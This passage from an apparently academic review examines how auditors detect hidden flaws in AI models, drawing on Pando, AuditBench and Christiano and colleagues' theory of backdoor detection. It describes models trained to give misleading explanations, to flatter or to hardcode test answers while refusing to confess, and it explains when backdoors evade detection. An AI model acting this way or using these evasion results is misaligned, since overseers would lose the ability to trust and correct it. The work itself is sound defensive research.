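Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. When they tested the measures on artificial heatmaps, maps of pure noise scored almost the same as ideal ones. As an alternative, they trained a classifier to judge from a heatmap whether the model behind it relied on a cue. For each of three cues (a square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The classifier learned from the heatmaps of 70 models of each kind and then judged the other 30.

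With maps from Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes, and about 99 to 100 per cent of the time on 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered three-dimensional scenes. Guessing would be right half the time. On 3dshapes, the classifier was still right at least 98 per cent of the time for images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would see nothing unusual in those maps.

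So heatmaps can contain evidence of a defect that people miss. However, the classifier was trained on 70 models with the same cue it then had to detect. An overseer who doesn't know the cue can't build such a training set, and a classifier trained on one cue may not recognise another. The reply therefore doesn't show that an auditor can use this evidence to find an unknown defect.

### Pando: predicting what a model will decide

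An auditor can also ask a language model for its reasons. If the model answers honestly, a tool that inspects its internals may seem useful only because the auditor never asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by training some models to explain themselves honestly and others to mislead.

The experiment used 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, fine-tuned to answer yes or no based on ten fields. In one scenario the model decides whether to buy a car, given fields such as its brand, colour and price. In another it decides whether a request violates policy, given fields such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to state the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false reason based on other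 fields, and a third had no training in giving reasons.

An AI agent then had to predict each model's decisions. It received ten random inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output on those inputs. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 further inputs. The score is the share of the model's answers predicted correctly.

Two of the tools were input attributions. The plain gradient method takes the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" and measures how fast it changes with the embedding eₜ of each token t in a field:

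field score = Σ ‖∂(score for "yes" − score for "no")/∂eₜ‖, summed over the field's tokens

The other method, relevance patching (RelP), replaces the gradient with relevance scores from a modified backward pass. The tools that read internal states included sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely next words. To get the model's own explanation, the researchers began its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue.

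| What the agent had besides the ten answers | No explanation training | Honest models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

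For honest models, asking the model was the best method. For the others, gradient-based attribution was the only kind of tool that consistently helped. The gains in the agent's predictions were modest, from 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points across the three groups. Attribution helped more with identifying the right fields. On a score that penalises both missing and wrongly named fields, RelP raised the agent's result from 62 to 78 per cent for models without explanation training. Predictions improved less because the agent still had to guess the exact thresholds from ten examples.

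### Why gradients helped

Zhong and colleagues analysed what determined each tool's scores for the five two-valued fields in the car scenario. After they accounted for which field was being scored and its value, whether the field was in the hidden rule explained a further 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores, 19 per cent for plain gradients, and at most 2 per cent for the other tools. Almost half the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored. They attribute these results to gradients tracking how the model uses a field to decide, while the other tools' scores mostly reflect which fields and values are in the input.

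They also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let I be the information that a tool's output carries about the model's answer to a new input, measured in natural units, beyond what the known answers and the model's own explanation already provide. Then

gain in the best achievable accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

A certificate would improve an auditor's predictions only if it added information of this kind. A proof that an attribution map is stable, for instance, might add none.

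The success of gradients doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear, and it concerns the worst possible model rather than the average over trained models.

Several features of the benchmark favour attribution. Every path through a hidden tree tests all the fields in the rule, and the splits are roughly balanced, so any ordinary input makes the model use every relevant field. A planted trigger is harder to find because it is absent from almost all inputs. The small number of queries also favours attribution. For models without honest explanations, RelP led by about 10 points with only three known answers, and its lead shrank as more answers were known. An auditor who can compute gradients has the model's weights, and so can usually run the model many more than ten times.

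A simple program designed with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree did nearly as well without using the model's internals. It generated many trees that fitted the ten answers and took a majority vote, scoring 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent on the three groups, better than plain gradients on two of them. An auditor of a real model doesn't know what form the hidden rule takes, so this program isn't a practical alternative, but it shows how much the task depends on guessing the right kind of rule.

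The training method may also have affected the comparison. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that *Pando*'s fine-tuning had damaged the models' ability to chat and reason normally. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method and reran nine tools. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so the damage may partly explain its poor result in *Pando*.

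Attribution can also mislead when applied to a model's internal features instead of its inputs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models with a backdoor that makes them answer in French. It warns that a feature in a late layer may get a high attribution because it helps produce French words, even though changing it doesn't control the backdoor. An auditor who trusted the score would have found part of how the model writes French, not what triggers the backdoor.

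### AuditBench: finding a behaviour nobody has described

In *Pando*, the agent knows what question the model answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open task in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests or writing code that only appears to solve a problem. For each behaviour, they used two ways to plant it (example conversations or fictional documents describing it) and two ways to train the model not to confess.

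The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under test. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it could also use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour. Each configuration had 16 attempts at each model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
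| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools use the model's responses rather than its internals. With one, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, and the agent gets all the responses at once. Another makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and with this second tool the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely did so without the tool, and none of the tools that use the model's internals helped.

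*AuditBench* included five such white-box tools: two kinds of steering (changing the model's activations to alter its behaviour), sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *AuditBench* did not include input attribution, so it doesn't show whether attribution would have helped.

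White-box tools did best on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Testing a tool only on easy models could therefore make it look far more useful than it is.

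### Useful evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave a tool's outputs to a language model in a single prompt and asked it to guess the behaviour. Separately, they checked whether individual outputs contained strong evidence. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, for three main reasons.

The agent often neglected a useful tool. In two thirds of the attempts where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often gave false confessions, which the agent spent time investigating. The agent also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For a model that hardcodes answers to programming tests, a sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but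 the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour.

A certificate could reduce false leads by proving that a tool's output is correct in some stated respect, but it wouldn't make an agent use the tool or think of the right hypothesis. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better at both, even without a certificate.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompt. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

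They then asked agents to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Agents predicted no better with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that describes activations in words than by reading the conversation alone. The third tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part and the behaviour, but explicitly presented one as the cause of the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes making such tools clearly useful to agents as an open challenge.

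Input attribution wasn't among the three tools here either. It is at least designed to measure how part of the input affects the output, which these tools rarely described. But an auditor who can edit the prompt can measure that effect directly. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues uses 5 to 15 edits and costs one or two dollars.

### When detecting a backdoor is possible at all

All these experiments depend on particular tools and agents. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask instead whether any method could detect a trigger. They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

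1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known class, such as decision trees of limited size.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks an input x*, the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x* but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to work out which. The defender has the function's complete description.

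The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker. The defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, as a monitor would, rather than find it in advance. Deciding whether a model has a backdoor without being given a suspicious input is harder. Christiano and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others showing that some backdoors make this computationally infeasible even with access to the weights.

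Defence is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it freely, the original and the backdoored function could swap roles, and the defender couldn't tell which was which. The positive results therefore don't cover attacks like the one on the toy filter, where the attacker chooses the code phrase. If t = 1 in only one request per thousand, a randomly drawn x* almost never contains t, and the filter behaves normally on it.

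**As hard as learning.** With unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of yes and no answers. It also determines how many examples one needs to learn a function from the class. The defender learns a new function from a random sample of the received function's answers, uses it to predict the answer on the given input, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the received function, the defender raises the alarm.

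The samples must be small enough to rarely include an input where f and f* differ, so each has about 1/(5ε) examples. For d = 100 and ε = 1 in a million, this is 200,000 examples, and the proof gives a chance of error of about 0.15 per cent. The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights, so for a large model the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change the output on an extremely small share of inputs.

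With limited computing time, any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, but defence is sometimes much faster than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random yes/no inputs, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and f and f* differ on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of all inputs. A leaf at depth k receives 2⁻ᵏ of the inputs, so the depths of the leaves that x* reaches in the two trees must add up to at least 60. In the original tree f, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more. In the backdoored tree f*, x* therefore almost certainly reaches a leaf deeper than 30, and the defender can detect the trigger by this unusual depth.

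This defence is connected to certified explanations, because the features tested on the path to a leaf are a sufficient explanation of the answer. The defender is in effect treating an unusually long explanation as a warning sign. That works for triggers that need many features at once, but it would miss the toy filter's trigger, which is a single feature.

For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The existence of one-way functions is the basic assumption of modern cryptography. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker uses it to hide the exception for x*. The result covers every efficient method, including computing an attribution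 map and inspecting it. It also applies to planted code phrases, because an attacker who can choose the trigger is at least as strong as one who cannot.

Large neural networks can compute such circuits, but Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction. They study backdoors as an analogy for a system that behaves well in training and badly when it no longer detects signs of training. Nobody has deliberately obfuscated such a system, and its overseer may also have the training data and records of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

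Detectors without a guarantee can work well in practice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a method that almost perfectly separates triggered from ordinary inputs in language models, including one trained to evade activation-based detectors. Such training is much weaker than cryptographic obfuscation, so this result is compatible with the theorem.

### What certificates would add to these audits

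A proof of sufficiency could prevent the false alarms on X-rays. If a clean classifier ignores the tag, remove-and-verify with a complete verifier always drops the tag's pixels, because letting them vary can't change the prediction. To confirm that a defective model relies on the tag, however, the proof would have to cover the same X-ray without the tag, and removing the tag is a much larger change than most verified explanations allow. Adebayo and colleagues also used networks as large as ResNet-50, which is far larger than the networks for which such proofs have worked.

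For an untagged X-ray, the region would have to include tagged X-rays, and an auditor who doesn't suspect tags has no reason to include them. The certified detection of tampered words has a similar limitation, because it needs two inputs that differ in a few words and get different labels. An auditor who had such a pair for the model that praises Anthropic researchers would already know most of what the audit is meant to find.

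*Pando* comes closest to the setting that certificates assume, because it has a fixed list of ten fields and a yes/no answer. Sufficient explanations for the ten known inputs would identify the fields in the rule, and ranges of allowed values could also reveal the thresholds. But a verifier can't handle a model with two billion weights. Sampling could estimate how often changing the other fields leaves the answer the same, but it requires more model runs than *Pando*'s fixed set of ten queries allows.

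*AuditBench* fits much less well. A conversation has no fixed list of features, and one of the hidden behaviours, growing more enthusiastic as the conversation goes on, doesn't depend on particular words. The model also outputs text rather than a label, so to apply a certificate for classifiers, the auditor would first have to sort responses into classes, such as "favours Russia" and "doesn't". To choose those classes, the auditor would already need the hypothesis that the investigation is supposed to produce.

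Even with a complete and correct list of reasons, the auditor must still decide which are harmful. Adebayo and colleagues point out that judging a cue to be spurious takes expertise in the subject. A proof that a hospital tag is enough to determine a child's predicted age group has the same form as a proof about the bones in the hand. In *Pando*'s policy scenario, a certificate might establish that "logging is off" is enough to make the model approve a request, but the auditor would still have to recognise why that is alarming.
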